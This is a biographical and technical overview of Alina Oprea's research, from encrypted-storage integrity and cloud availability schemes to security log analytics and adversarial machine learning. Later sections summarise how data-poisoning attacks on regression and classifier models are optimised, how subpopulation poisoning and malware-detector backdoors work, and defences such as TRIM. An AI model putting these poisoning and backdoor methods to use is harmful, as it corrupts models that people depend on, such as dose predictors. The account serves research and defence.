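# Alina Oprea: a career from storage security to adversarial machine learning

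## From Bucharest to a Carnegie Mellon doctorate in storage security

Alina Oprea is a computer scientist and a professor in the Khoury College of Computer Sciences at Northeastern University in Boston. She works where computer security meets machine learning, and many of her recent papers describe attacks on machine-learning systems or defences against them. She started somewhere else. Her doctorate, and several years of work after it, went into the problem of keeping data safe on somebody else's disks. Oprea's homepage gives the main dates:

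- 2000: bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science, University of Bucharest
- 2003: master's degree in computer science, Carnegie Mellon University
- 2007: PhD in computer science, Carnegie Mellon University
- 2007 to 2016: research scientist at RSA Laboratories, where she co-designed the cloud storage system HAIL and won a TR35 award from *Technology Review* in 2011
- Autumn 2016: move to Northeastern University

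### Some basic ideas

Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, so that only someone who holds the key can read it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, 20 bytes long in the function Oprea used for her doctoral work. Given some data, nobody should be able to find different data with the same hash. An untrusted server stores data for a client but may return the wrong data, because its owner is dishonest or someone has broken into it. Encryption stops such a server from reading the data, but the client also needs an integrity check to detect whether the server has altered the data or swapped in an old version.

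A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. A malware detector, for instance, can learn from a large set of programs labelled "harmful" or "harmless". Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such models and defences against them. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained detector misbehaves. In an evasion attack, the attacker edits a harmful program until the already trained detector lets it through. In a privacy attack, the attacker probes the model to learn something about its training data.

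### How she came to the field

Northeastern University's *New professor builds applications that combat cyberattacks* (2016) traces Oprea's interest in cryptography to a class she took in her final year at Bucharest. She then wrote her undergraduate thesis on offline digital cash, electronic money that a shop can accept without contacting the bank, which makes it hard to stop a customer from spending the same coin twice.

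Oprea's adviser at Carnegie Mellon was Michael Reiter. In her doctoral thesis, *Efficient Cryptographic Techniques for Securing Storage Systems* (2007), she thanks him for "the first insight into the field of applied cryptography". Her first papers there had little to do with storage. One, written with Philip MacKenzie and Reiter in 2003, was about automatically generating two-party computations, in which two parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. Another, from 2004, was about using a trusted mobile device to secure a remote terminal session.

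Reiter chaired the thesis committee. Its other members were Gregory Ganger, Dawn Song and Christian Cachin of IBM's research laboratory in Zurich. Cachin had mentored Oprea there one summer and suggested the project that became the fourth chapter.

### A server the client does not trust

By the mid-2000s, companies had begun to rent storage from outside providers, and Oprea's thesis considers this arrangement from the client's point of view. The client keeps its files, cut into blocks of 1 or 4 kilobytes, on a server that an adversary may control completely. The server answers requests, but not necessarily correctly. The client can trust only a small amount of storage, either its own or on a dedicated machine in its organisation.

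The obvious way to check integrity is to keep a hash of every block in trusted storage, but a terabyte in 1-kilobyte blocks needs about 20 gigabytes of hashes. The hashes couldn't be attached to the blocks on the server either, because Oprea wanted to keep the server's interface unchanged, so an encrypted block had to be exactly as long as the original.

In 2005, Oprea, Reiter and Yang found a way around this in *Space-Efficient Block Storage Integrity* by combining two observations. First, most blocks that people write to disk have low entropy, because text, program code and similar data repeat some byte values far more often than others. Second, if the client encrypts with a suitable cipher and the server changes even one bit of an encrypted block, the whole block decrypts to data that looks random. They chose a tweakable cipher, which scrambles a whole block at once and takes an extra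 public input, the tweak, such as the block's address.

Before encrypting a block, the client measures how random it looks and stores its hash only if it looks random. When the client reads a block back, it decrypts the block and measures again. It accepts an orderly block at once, but rejects a random-looking block if its hash is not among those stored. The client therefore needs trusted storage only for the few blocks that looked random before encryption, since randomness after decryption would not reveal tampering with them.

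The measure of randomness is the empirical entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the fraction of bytes in the block that have the value i. A block that repeats a single byte scores 0, and the maximum is 8. Oprea and colleagues generated 100,000 random blocks of 1,024 bytes, and all of them scored between 7.73 and 7.86. Blocks from a real disk ranged from 0.01 to 7.99, with fewer than 2% above 7.73. A threshold just below the lowest random score separates the two groups fairly cleanly.

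Oprea proves that a server making q attempts can get a forged block accepted with probability at most roughly (q + 1)α, plus small terms for the chance of breaking the cipher or the hash. Here α is the chance that a truly random block passes for an orderly one. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends mainly on α, but the proof gives little information about α at realistic block sizes. For the byte-by-byte test, the mathematical bound on α becomes strong only with blocks of about 16 megabytes. Oprea calls this bound "mostly of theoretical interest" and sets the threshold by experiment. Testing 100,000 blocks can directly show only that random blocks pass as orderly less often than about one time in tens of thousands. The narrow spread of the scores suggests that the true rate is much lower, but does not prove it.

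The basic scheme is also vulnerable to replay attacks. If the client writes one orderly block to an address and later overwrites it with another, the server can return the older block, still correctly encrypted, and the client will accept it. To prevent this, the client counts the writes to each address and includes the count in the tweak, so an old block decrypts under the wrong tweak and turns into noise. Most addresses in the disk records were written only once, so a single bit is enough for them, and the client keeps full counters only for the rest.

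Oprea and colleagues tested the schemes on a month of disk activity from one author's Linux machine. Storing a hash for every block took 16.262 megabytes on the client, compared with 0.022 megabytes for the basic scheme and 0.351 for the replay-safe one. The thesis gives much smaller totals for the same kind of comparison, 854 kilobytes for the full list of hashes and 16 for the replay-safe scheme. In both, the replay-safe scheme needs about 2% of the storage that a full list does. The test was narrow, since it covered only one researcher's desktop, used mainly for browsing, compiling and editing text, and that kind of use suits the method. The paper won the best paper award at the 2005 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

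### Against the Merkle tree

The Merkle tree was the standard method for files and a stronger baseline than a list of hashes. Each leaf is the hash of one block, and each node above is the hash of its two children joined together, up to a single root. The client keeps only the root in trusted storage and leaves the rest on the server. To check a block, the client fetches the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, recomputes the root and compares it with the stored one. For a file of 1,024 blocks, it fetches ten hashes. The tree also detects replays, since the root always reflects the latest version.

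To compete, the new method had to use only a small, fixed amount of trusted storage per file. Oprea and Reiter achieved this in their 2007 paper *Integrity Checking in Cryptographic File Systems with Constant Trusted Storage* by building a Merkle tree over only the random-looking blocks. Storing a separate write counter for every block would take a lot of space, but programs tend to write files from beginning to end, so neighbouring blocks usually have the same count and can share one entry. On records of file traffic at Harvard, this cut the space for counters by a factor of 7.66 to 30.

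They also tried a variant based on compression. If a 4,096-byte block shrinks to 4,064 bytes or less, the client can use the freed space for a 20-byte authentication code, a kind of hash that requires a secret key. Only blocks that don't shrink that much go into the tree.

Oprea and Reiter built all three methods into EncFS, an open-source encrypting file system, and timed them on files from a desktop machine. The figures compare the total time for each new method with that for a full Merkle tree:

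| Files | Method | Writing | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, object and program files | Randomness test | 32% better | 21% better |
| Text, object and program files | Compression | within 4% | 25% better |
| Images and compressed archives | Randomness test | up to 4% worse | up to 18% worse |
| Images and compressed archives | Compression | 38% worse | within 1% |

On the orderly files, the randomness test also cut the integrity data that the client had to fetch or update per block by a factor of about 93. The losses in the lower half of the table occur because images and archives are already compressed. Their blocks look random, so the client still maintains most of a Merkle tree and also has to run the test and a slower cipher. Even these files were only about 70% random-looking. When Oprea and Reiter replayed the Harvard traffic with only random-looking content, running time rose by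 as much as 54% for the randomness test and 61% for compression.

The value of the method therefore depends on what people store. Oprea and Reiter found that an average of 28% of blocks looked random in home directories on eight Linux machines in their university department, which favours the new methods. Such a small sample is weak evidence for a general claim, and they do not make one. They recommend that a file system offer all three methods, and that applications that mostly share audio and video keep using the Merkle tree.

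In her doctoral work, Oprea showed that most data blocks don't need a stored fingerprint. Northeastern's profile describes the work as a "digital fingerprint" for stored data, which is fair for a general reader but closer to the method she was trying to improve on.

### Taking a key away

The fourth chapter, joint work with Cachin and Michael Backes, deals with files shared by a group whose members all hold the same file key. The owner must change the key when someone leaves, but re-encrypting a large file all at once can be prohibitively slow. Under lazy revocation, the system re-encrypts a block only when somebody next writes to it. The person who left could already have copied the old contents, so the delay exposes little.

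The drawback is that one file soon contains blocks encrypted under many different keys. Storing every old key would need trusted storage that grows with each revocation. The group needs a way for a member with the current key to work out every earlier key but no later one.

In a chain, the owner starts from a secret seed, applies a one-way function repeatedly, and hands out the results in reverse order. A member can apply the function to recover older keys but cannot reverse it to get newer ones. Recovering old keys can be slow, because going from key t back to key i takes t − i steps. After 1,024 revocations, a member who wants the first key must take 1,023 steps.

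The thesis replaces the chain with a binary tree. Anyone with a node's key can compute the keys of the two nodes below it, but not the key of the node above. The scheme works because the owner uses both children before their parent. In a tree of seven nodes, keys 1 and 2 belong to the two leaves on the left and key 3 to their parent. A member who receives key 3 can compute keys 1 and 2, so the owner need not send them again. Key 4 belongs to a leaf on the right, so the member then holds keys 3 and 4, which are enough to obtain all four keys used so far. The root comes last. Computing any earlier key takes at most as many steps as the height of the tree, which is about ten for a thousand or so revocations.

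Oprea measured the difference for 1,024 revocations. One of the methods she compared is based on RSA, a public-key cipher, and generalises the method in Plutus, an existing file system.

| Scheme | Steps from the last key to the first | Longest time for a member to recover a key | Size of what the member holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,023 | 2.5 ms | 32 bytes |
| RSA-based | 1,023, each much slower | 32.96 ms | 128 bytes |
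| Tree | about 10 | 0.025 ms | up to 172 bytes |

The tree is a hundred times faster than the chain in the worst case, in exchange for 140 bytes. Few users would mind the chain's 2.5 milliseconds at this scale, so the stronger reason to prefer the tree is that it scales better. Doubling the number of revocations doubles the work in a chain but adds just one level to the tree. With a tree that has room for 2²⁵ revocations, more than 33 million, the owner's slowest update in the tests took about 0.2 milliseconds.

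The fifth chapter is purely theoretical. It covers the case where several users read and write one encrypted file at the same time, and the file and its key may pass through separate systems and get out of sync. Oprea proves that, under certain restrictions, the encrypted file stays consistent if and only if the writes have a valid order in which the key version never decreases.

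## RSA Laboratories, 2007 to 2016: cloud storage and attack detection

RSA Laboratories, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the research group of RSA, the security division of the data-storage company EMC. Oprea could continue her work on storage there, and she later gained access to the security logs of a very large company, which few academics have.

Ari Juels, a cryptographer at the laboratory, co-wrote most of Oprea's papers from these years. Kevin Bowers and Marten van Dijk, also at RSA, worked with her on cloud storage, as did Ronald Rivest of MIT, one of the three inventors of the RSA cipher. Ting-Fang Yen and Zhou Li later worked with her on detecting attacks. Her Northeastern University staff profile, *Alina Oprea*, lists her as co-inventor on 20 patents, without dates.

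### Checking a file without downloading it

The integrity checks in Oprea's thesis work only when a client reads a block back. But a company may not open its archived financial records for years, and by then it may be too late to repair any damage. Downloading the whole archive every week would catch damage in time, but it would be very expensive.

Juels and Kaliski, in *PORs* (2007), proposed a more efficient way, the proof of retrievability, a short exchange in which a storage server convinces a client that a whole file can still be recovered. They begin with a simple scheme in which the client computes a hash of the file with a secret key before uploading it, and keeps the result. To check the file later, the client sends the server the key and asks for the same hash. The server cannot answer without the file, but it has to read the whole file for every check. The client also needs a new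 key and a new stored hash each time, since a dishonest server could save the old answer and delete the file.

Spot checks cost much less. The client asks for blocks at a few random positions and verifies each one with an authentication code, which the server can store next to the data. The client keeps only a secret key. If a fraction f of the blocks is bad and the client checks c random blocks, the chance of finding at least one bad block is

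1 − (1 − f)ᶜ.

| Bad blocks | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Three hundred checks detect damage to 1% of a file's blocks about 95% of the time, however large the file is. They would almost always miss a single bad block in a million, even though one bad block can ruin a file.

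An error-correcting code closes this gap. Before uploading, the client adds redundant "parity" blocks, from which it can rebuild the file as long as the damage stays below some limit. If an attacker damages more than that, a spot check will probably detect it. In the version by Juels and Kaliski, the client hides random check blocks among the encrypted data and later asks for some of them. The check blocks typically take up about 2% of the stored file, and the whole encoding makes the file about 15% larger.

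This argument fails if the attacker can target the damage. Encoding a file of several gigabytes with a single error-correcting code is impractical, so the client divides the file into small groups of blocks and encodes each group separately. An attacker who knew the groups could destroy one by damaging a few dozen blocks out of more than a hundred million, and spot checks would almost never detect the damage. In *Proofs of Retrievability* (2009), Bowers, Juels and Oprea prevent this by choosing the groups with a secret shuffle, then encrypting and shuffling the parity blocks. The attacker can then do no better than damage blocks at random.

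They also added a second code, which the server applies to its answers as it computes them. The client can then rebuild the file even if the server answers wrongly fairly often, so it needs fewer checks to rule out an error rate too high to repair. With about 14% extra storage for parity, one version of the new scheme needed 20 checks to match the level of security the original reached with 400.

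Their Java prototype encoded files at about 3 megabytes a second. At that speed a 4-gigabyte file takes more than 20 minutes, which is tolerable for an archive that the client encodes once. The scheme does not suit files that change often, because changing one block also requires changing parity blocks. No proof of retrievability can stop a provider from passing every check and then refusing to return the file.

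### HAIL: several providers instead of one

Finding out that a file is beyond repair is little help if it was the only copy. Bowers, Juels and Oprea started from this problem in *HAIL* (2009), short for "High-Availability and Integrity Layer". HAIL spreads a file over several storage providers, so that when the client finds damage at one, it can rebuild the missing part from the others.

Bowers and colleagues assume an unusually strong attacker. They divide time into periods, which might be weeks. In each period the attacker can take over at most b of the n servers, but it can choose different ones each time and so eventually reach them all. At the end of each period the servers get clean software again, but any damage to the stored data remains. The researchers argue that if the attacker were weaker and some fixed set of servers were never compromised, the client could encode the file once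 and never need to check it.

Keeping a full copy on every server does not stop such an attacker. Suppose there are 20 servers and the attacker can take over three at a time. Each week it makes the same change to one block on three different servers. After four weeks, 12 of the 20 copies of that block are wrong, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. The client samples only a few positions, so it has probably never checked that block.

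HAIL prevents this with two layers of redundancy. One can picture the file as a grid in which each column sits on a different server:

- Down each column, the client adds parity blocks that repair small amounts of damage on that server.
- Across each row, it adds parity blocks, stored on additional servers, that repair the loss of whole servers.

The client also masks the row parity with values derived from a secret key. Each parity block therefore also serves as an authentication code, which saves storage and lets the client compare a row with what it originally uploaded. Checking only that the servers agree with one another would not prevent the creeping attack.

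To run a check, the client names a random set of rows, and each server returns one short combination of its blocks in those rows. If a server gives too many wrong answers, the client downloads all the shares, reconstructs the file and replaces the bad shares. This takes a lot of work, but the client does it only after finding a fault.

In one example, with weekly periods and three corrupted servers per period, 17 servers keep the chance of losing the file to about one in a million over two years. The file is split across eight of them, so total storage is a little over twice the file's size, instead of the 17 times needed to keep a full copy on every server. Few companies would want contracts with 17 independent providers, though. The requirements are much easier to meet if the attacker can damage stored data but not the software that answers the checks. Four servers can then withstand one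 corruption per period, with a failure chance of about three in a million each period.

These availability figures come from mathematical analysis. The prototype covered only the encoding step, which Bowers and colleagues timed on a 1-gigabyte file. The time needed to compute the column parity depended only on the file's size, while the time for the row parity grew in proportion to the number of additional servers. The masking step was slow, which they attributed mainly to the Java cryptography library. They did not test HAIL with real providers or a simulated attacker, so the prototype is evidence that encoding is feasible but says little about the rest of the system.

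### Files that change, and promises about hardware

Iris, a file system that Oprea built with Emil Stefanov, van Dijk and Juels in 2012, handled files in daily use, whereas HAIL was best suited to archives. Juels and Oprea describe its design in *New Approaches to Security and Availability for Cloud Data* (2013). A trusted gateway inside the company sits between its users and the cloud. It holds the root of a Merkle tree over the version numbers of all blocks, stored compactly as in Oprea's thesis work. The gateway also keeps the parity blocks and backs them up to the cloud only from time to time, so a dishonest provider cannot work out the groups by watching which parity blocks change together. In tests, processing at the gateway added at most 15% to the delay of an operation, and throughput stayed fairly constant for about 100 clients working at once.

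Other projects tested claims about a provider's machines. A provider may promise three copies of a file, but all three could be on one disk, where a single crash could destroy them. RAFT, a 2011 system by Bowers, van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest, checks for this by timing how long the provider takes to return randomly chosen blocks. A rotating disk needs perhaps 10 milliseconds to move to each random block, so fetching 300 blocks takes about three seconds from one disk but one second from three disks working in parallel. A slow response suggests that the provider is using too few disks. The test depends on the slowness of rotating disks, so it would not work on solid-state drives.

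HomeAlone, also from 2011, lets cloud customers who pay extra for a server of their own check for signs of anyone else's activity on it. Oprea developed it with Yinqian Zhang, Juels and her former adviser Reiter. Cloud providers normally run several customers' virtual machines on one physical server, and earlier research on Amazon's cloud had found that an attacker could get placed on the same server as a chosen victim. The attacker might then pick up information through shared hardware such as the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Juels and Oprea recommend a dedicated server only for extremely sensitive work, since sharing hardware is much of what makes the cloud cheap.

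*Technology Review* put Oprea on its 2011 TR35 list of innovators under 35. In the citation, *Alina Oprea*, Cass (2011) credits her with the digital fingerprint from her thesis, with helping to create HAIL and with helping to lead the development of HomeAlone. Cass also writes that her software can "guarantee" that data has not been tampered with and will stay accessible. That is too strong, because HAIL offers only a very high probability, and only while the attacker controls no more than the assumed number of providers at a time.

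### FlipIt: assuming the attacker gets in

All of this work relies on the client keeping a secret key. Attackers broke into RSA itself in 2011, according to *FlipThem*, a later extension of Oprea's work by another group. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest (2013) list RSA among several recent victims, along with Google and Lockheed Martin. Such intruders can steal keys and remain unnoticed for a long time, so the four researchers asked how a defender should act if attackers will get in again and again.

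Their answer takes the form of a game. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can seize it at any moment by paying for a move. For the defender, a move might be resetting the password or reinstalling the server. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each tries to maximise

benefit = fraction of time in control − (cost per move × moves per unit of time).

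One result is that a defender who moves fast enough can make the attacker give up. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as five days of control are worth, and the defender resets the server every eight days. An attacker who knows nothing about the timing breaks in at a random point between two resets and gets four days of control on average. The attacker therefore loses money on average and does best not to attack.

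An attacker that learns the time of the last reset does better, because it can break in right after each reset and keep control for almost eight days. The defender then has to reset more often than every five days, which makes sense only if a reset takes far fewer resources than a break-in. The defender can instead make the resets unpredictable by drawing the waiting times between them from an exponential distribution, so that knowing the time of the last reset doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best reply is then to move at regular intervals, ignoring what it has learned.

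The practical advice is to make resets cheap and frequent. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to setting password rules, changing cryptographic keys, refreshing virtual machines and auditing cloud providers. The advice is sensible, but a company can't calculate its ideal reset schedule without knowing what a break-in costs its attackers, and it usually has no good way to find out. The model also assumes that a reset removes the intruder.

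At Northeastern, Oprea returned to the game. In *QFlip* (2019), she and Oakley had a player learn its strategy by trial and error. In *PoolFlip* (2025), Cadet, Boboila and colleagues trained defenders against a population of opponents to prepare them for unfamiliar ones.

### Beehive: a terabyte of logs a day

In FlipIt, information about the opponent helps a player, so a defender has good reason to watch the system closely. Companies already collected plenty of data for this. At EMC, security products and network devices produced about 1.4 billion log messages a day, roughly a terabyte. Analysts mostly searched the logs by hand or looked for signatures of known threats, and neither method works well against new malware.

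In *Beehive* (2013), Yen, Oprea and colleagues built a system that searched these logs for unusual behaviour. This is security analytics, the search for signs of attack in large volumes of logs, often with machine learning. Much of the work was cleaning the data. Devices around the world recorded the time differently, so Beehive compared each device's clock with the central log system's and corrected for the most common difference. Most logs also identified a machine only by its network address, which could belong to a different machine the next day. Beehive reconstructed which machine had each address at a given time, and identified more than 78,000 machines that each had a single main user.

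For every such machine, Beehive computed 15 numbers a day. They included:

- how many outside websites it contacted that nobody in the company had visited before
- how many connections the company's web filter blocked
- whether it ran software that identified itself in an unfamiliar way
- whether its traffic showed sudden spikes

A clustering algorithm, which needs no examples labelled "infected" or "clean", then grouped machines with similar numbers. Most office computers behave alike, so they end up together, and Beehive reported the machines outside the main groups to analysts.

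Yen and colleagues tested Beehive on two weeks of EMC's data, more than 6 terabytes. It found malware infections and breaches of company policy, such as file sharing, that EMC's existing tools and staff had missed. Because nobody had a complete list of the infections in the network, the team and EMC's security staff had to judge the reports by hand. They could confirm that an alarm was right this way, but they could not measure how many infections Beehive had overlooked.

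### Following an infection from one machine to the next

Beehive analysed each machine's behaviour separately. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (Oprea, Li and colleagues, 2014), which Oprea presented at a conference in 2015, used the connections between machines and websites. It was based on the observation that an infected computer usually contacts several of the attacker's domains within a short time. For example, one domain delivers the malware and another sends it instructions.

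The method first selects domains that are new to the company and that only a few machines have contacted. At the company studied, which had over 100,000 machines, this still left about 50,000 domains a day. The method then builds a network linking each machine to the domains it has contacted. Starting from a machine or domain known to be bad, it scores the rare domains nearby. A domain scores higher if, for example, the same machines contacted it at about the same time as a known bad one. The method adds the most suspicious domains to its starting set and repeats the process. It is based on belief propagation, which passes estimates along the links of a network.

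If the company has no known case to start from, the method searches for a machine that contacts a rare domain at regular intervals, as malware often does when it checks for instructions. Only four of 43 malware samples from one well-known hacking group randomised their timing.

Oprea and colleagues tried the method on two very different data sets:

| | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Large company |
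|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.15 terabytes of domain look-ups | about 38 terabytes of web traffic logs |
| Attacks | 20, simulated by experts | real and unknown |
| Correct detections | 98.33% | 77.07% confirmed as malicious or suspicious |
| Missed | 6.25% | unknown |

The company's logs are the better test, even though the result looks worse. The method flagged 375 domains in a month, and manual investigation confirmed 289 of them. The company's own security products had missed these 289, and 98 were still unknown several months later to VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus products. The other 86 flagged domains were unconfirmed, a manageable number of possible false alarms for a company of this size. EMC later used methods from this line of work in production.

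### Why machine learning came in

In her storage work, Oprea could define exactly what counted as damage and prove how likely a client was to find it, but intrusions have no such definition. A visit to an unfamiliar website may come from an infection or from an employee planning a holiday, and telling them apart depends on knowing what is normal in that company. With over a billion messages a day, nobody could write all the rules for normal behaviour by hand, so Oprea and her colleagues had a program learn them from the data. Her group at Northeastern, the NDS2 Lab, now lists both Beehive and the 2015 study on its page *AI and Machine Learning for Threat Detection*.

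With this change, Oprea also lost the guarantees. A detector that has learned what infections usually look like can fail when an attacker behaves differently, and the four malware samples with random timing were already harder to detect from their timing. Such a detector is also vulnerable to data poisoning, which Oprea later studied at Northeastern. The earliest course listed on her homepage is a seminar on security analytics from autumn 2016.

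## Northeastern and the turn to attacks on machine learning

Oprea joined Northeastern in autumn 2016 as an associate professor. She and Cristina Nita-Rotaru direct the Network and Distributed Systems Security Lab (NDS2).

Oprea's first plans at Northeastern continued her work on Beehive. In October 2016, a Northeastern article reported that she and researchers at Boston University were building a monitoring system for the Massachusetts Open Cloud, a public cloud that universities and companies were setting up together. She wanted to use machine learning to profile normal activity, so that data leaks, hijacked accounts and misuse of cloud services would stand out. The article describes machine learning as a tool for defenders and does not mention attacks on the models themselves.

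But she had already begun to work on such attacks. A preprint from August 2016, which lists her affiliation as Northeastern, deals with data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data. A workshop paper by the same four authors, *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, won the best paper award at the 2017 ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec). So the turn dates from about the time of her move. On her Northeastern research page, Oprea argues that attackers have more to gain from manipulating models as critical applications come to depend on them, but she does not say there why she entered the field. She also kept working on threat detection and published new detection systems in 2017 and 2018.

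### Poisoning a regression model

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a house price, as a weighted sum of known quantities, such as floor area and number of rooms. The learner picks the weights that give the smallest average squared error on the training data. Squaring gives large errors a lot of influence, so a few badly placed points can pull the whole fit towards them.

In the 2016 preprint *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Liu, Li and colleagues assumed that a few underlying factors could nearly reproduce the many columns of the legitimate data. Their method first recovers those factors and then fits a model to them, leaving out the points with the largest errors. They proved that if the attacker can add enough points, no method can reliably recover the factors.

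Two years later Oprea and her doctoral student Matthew Jagielski, with Nita-Rotaru and three researchers from elsewhere, dropped that assumption, which they said real data rarely satisfies. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) studied both the attack and the defence. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

They describe poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels:

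- The attacker chooses poison points P to maximise the error of the model θ(P) on clean data.
- The learner chooses θ(P) to minimise the error on the training data and P together.

To work out how much damage a poison point does, an attacker must work out which model the learner will fit to the poisoned data. For linear regression, calculus gives an exact formula for how the fitted model shifts when one poison point moves slightly. The attacker can therefore start with some points, move each in the direction that increases the error, refit the model and repeat until the error stops growing. Earlier attacks of this kind targeted classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and kept each poison point's label fixed. In regression the label is a number, so Jagielski and colleagues adjusted it as well. In one case, this helped make the attack 6.83 times as damaging as a version adapted from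 earlier work.

They also designed a faster attack that needs only rough statistics of the training data and the ability to query the model. It draws points from a distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real data, then pushes their values to the extremes. It was usually somewhat less damaging than the optimised attack, but on the house-price data it took about a tenth of a second instead of more than five minutes.

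The tests used records of 5,700 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, loans from the Lending Club platform, and 1,460 house sales. Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each and let the attacker control between 4% and 20% of the training data. In the worst case, poisoning multiplied the model's error by 155.7.

For warfarin they translated the error into doses. The table shows how far the predicted dose moved when a fifth of the training data was poisoned, for two common variants of linear regression:

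| Share of patients | Ridge: dose changed by at least | LASSO: dose changed by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

With 8% poison, half of the patients still had their predicted dose changed by about 75%. This was an experiment, and no patient received such a dose. A doctor would probably question a dose several times the usual one, but smaller changes are more worrying in practice because they are easier to miss.

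### TRIM

The defence in the 2018 paper, TRIM, starts from the fact that the learner could simply leave out the poison if it knew which points were poisoned. It doesn't know, so it alternates between guessing the good points and fitting a model to them. Suppose a data set has 100 honest points and 20 poisoned ones:

1. Pick 100 of the 120 points at random and fit a model to them.
2. Compute the model's error on all 120 points.
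3. Keep the 100 points with the smallest errors and fit a new model to those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Some poison points may survive, but only if they lie close to the fitted model, where they do little harm. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops. They also prove a limit on the damage. If there are r poison points for every honest one, the best possible choice of points gives a model whose error, on at least a fraction 1 − r of the honest data, is at most

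1 / (1 − r)

times the error of a model trained without poison. In the example r is 0.2, so the factor is 1.25. The proof applies to the best possible choice, however, and TRIM may settle on a worse one. The experiments therefore have to show how well it works in practice. On the ridge and LASSO models, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Huber regression, a classic method for data with outliers, in one test made the error 3.28 times as large as with no defence at all.

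Later research has weakened this result considerably. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed attacks that aim both to damage the model and to keep the poison points close to the honest data. Each point then does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them, but TRIM can no longer distinguish them from honest points. In one constructed example, it removed several honest points and none of the poisoned ones. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences they tested, including TRIM, made the model perform worse than it did with no defence.

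Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also object that most such defences require the defender to know what share of the data is poisoned. In the example above, the defender has to specify that 100 points are honest, a number real defenders seldom have. TRIM remains a good defence against the attacks of 2018, but someone choosing a defence today could not rely on it alone.

### Harming one group and sparing the rest

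An attack that ruins every prediction is easy to notice. Earlier researchers had described two kinds that are harder to detect. A targeted attack makes the model fail on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor attack makes it fail on any input that contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern in the corner of an image, so the attacker has to alter the input as well as the training data.

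*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) added a kind of poisoning attack that needs neither a trigger nor a list of targets. The attacker picks a natural group within the data and makes the model fail on that group, including members the attacker has never seen, but work normally on everyone else. Oprea was the senior member of the team, which published the work at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in 2021.

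The attacker needs a data set similar to the victim's, but doesn't need the victim's own data or model. The attacker can choose a group by known attributes, such as education, race and gender in census records, or train a separate model and cluster the examples that it represents in similar ways. The attacker then mislabels examples from the chosen group and adds them to the victim's training data.

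Adding 126 such points, about 0.5% of the training set, raised the error on one group of images in the CIFAR-10 collection to 74%. In a face data set, 29 points raised the error on one group by 50%. These groups were among the most vulnerable, and the effect was typically smaller. In the census data, adding as many poison points as the group had members raised the error by 47 percentage points for the worst-hit group, but by an average of 15 for the ten worst. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines why some groups are so much easier to attack than others.

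TRIM and three other defences had clear limits against this attack, probably because a large neural network can learn a mislabelled group as easily as any other pattern, so the poison points no longer have unusually large errors. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no defence is possible for models that judge each input only by similar training examples. If an attacker's examples outnumber the clean ones in a small region, the attacker controls the model's predictions there. The proof does not cover neural networks in general.

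In the same year Oprea, Giorgio Severi and two co-authors published a paper on planting backdoors in malware detectors, which connected her newer work on attacks on machine learning to her earlier work in security.

### Poisoning as a measuring instrument

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, and the number epsilon (ε) sets how strict the limit is. In its simplest form it requires that, for any two data sets differing in one record, and any outcome,

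probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it,

and the same with the two data sets swapped. Suppose someone has to guess whether a record was in the training data, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. With ε = 1 they can be right at most 73% of the time. With ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly any protection.

The standard way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the model in many small steps, each computed from a batch of examples. DP-SGD limits how much any one example can affect a step (called clipping) and adds random noise. This makes it possible to prove an upper limit on ε, but the real leakage could be far smaller. Companies had an incentive to hope it was, because a strict ε makes models less accurate.

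*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used data poisoning to measure the privacy of DP-SGD. Differential privacy guarantees that one record barely changes the model, while a poisoner tries to make a few records change it a lot. If the poisoner succeeds, the guarantee cannot be very strong. Other researchers had proposed differential privacy as a defence against poisoning, but this use of poisoning was new.

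The audit works as follows. The auditor trains many models on a data set and many more on the same data with a poison point put in, then applies a test that guesses from each finished model whether the poison was there. Suppose the test says "poisoned" for 30% of the poisoned models and for 10% of the clean ones. The definition requires 0.30 ≤ e^ε × 0.10, so

ε ≥ ln(0.30 / 0.10) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

A proof that ε is at most 4 would be consistent with this, but a claim that ε is 0.5 would be false. The two percentages are estimates from a limited number of models, so the auditor has to allow for chance error. With 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, the figure of 1.1 drops to about 0.6. With that many models, even a test that never made a mistake could establish a lower bound of at most 4.54. If the auditor inserts several poison points, the result must also be divided by the number of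 points.

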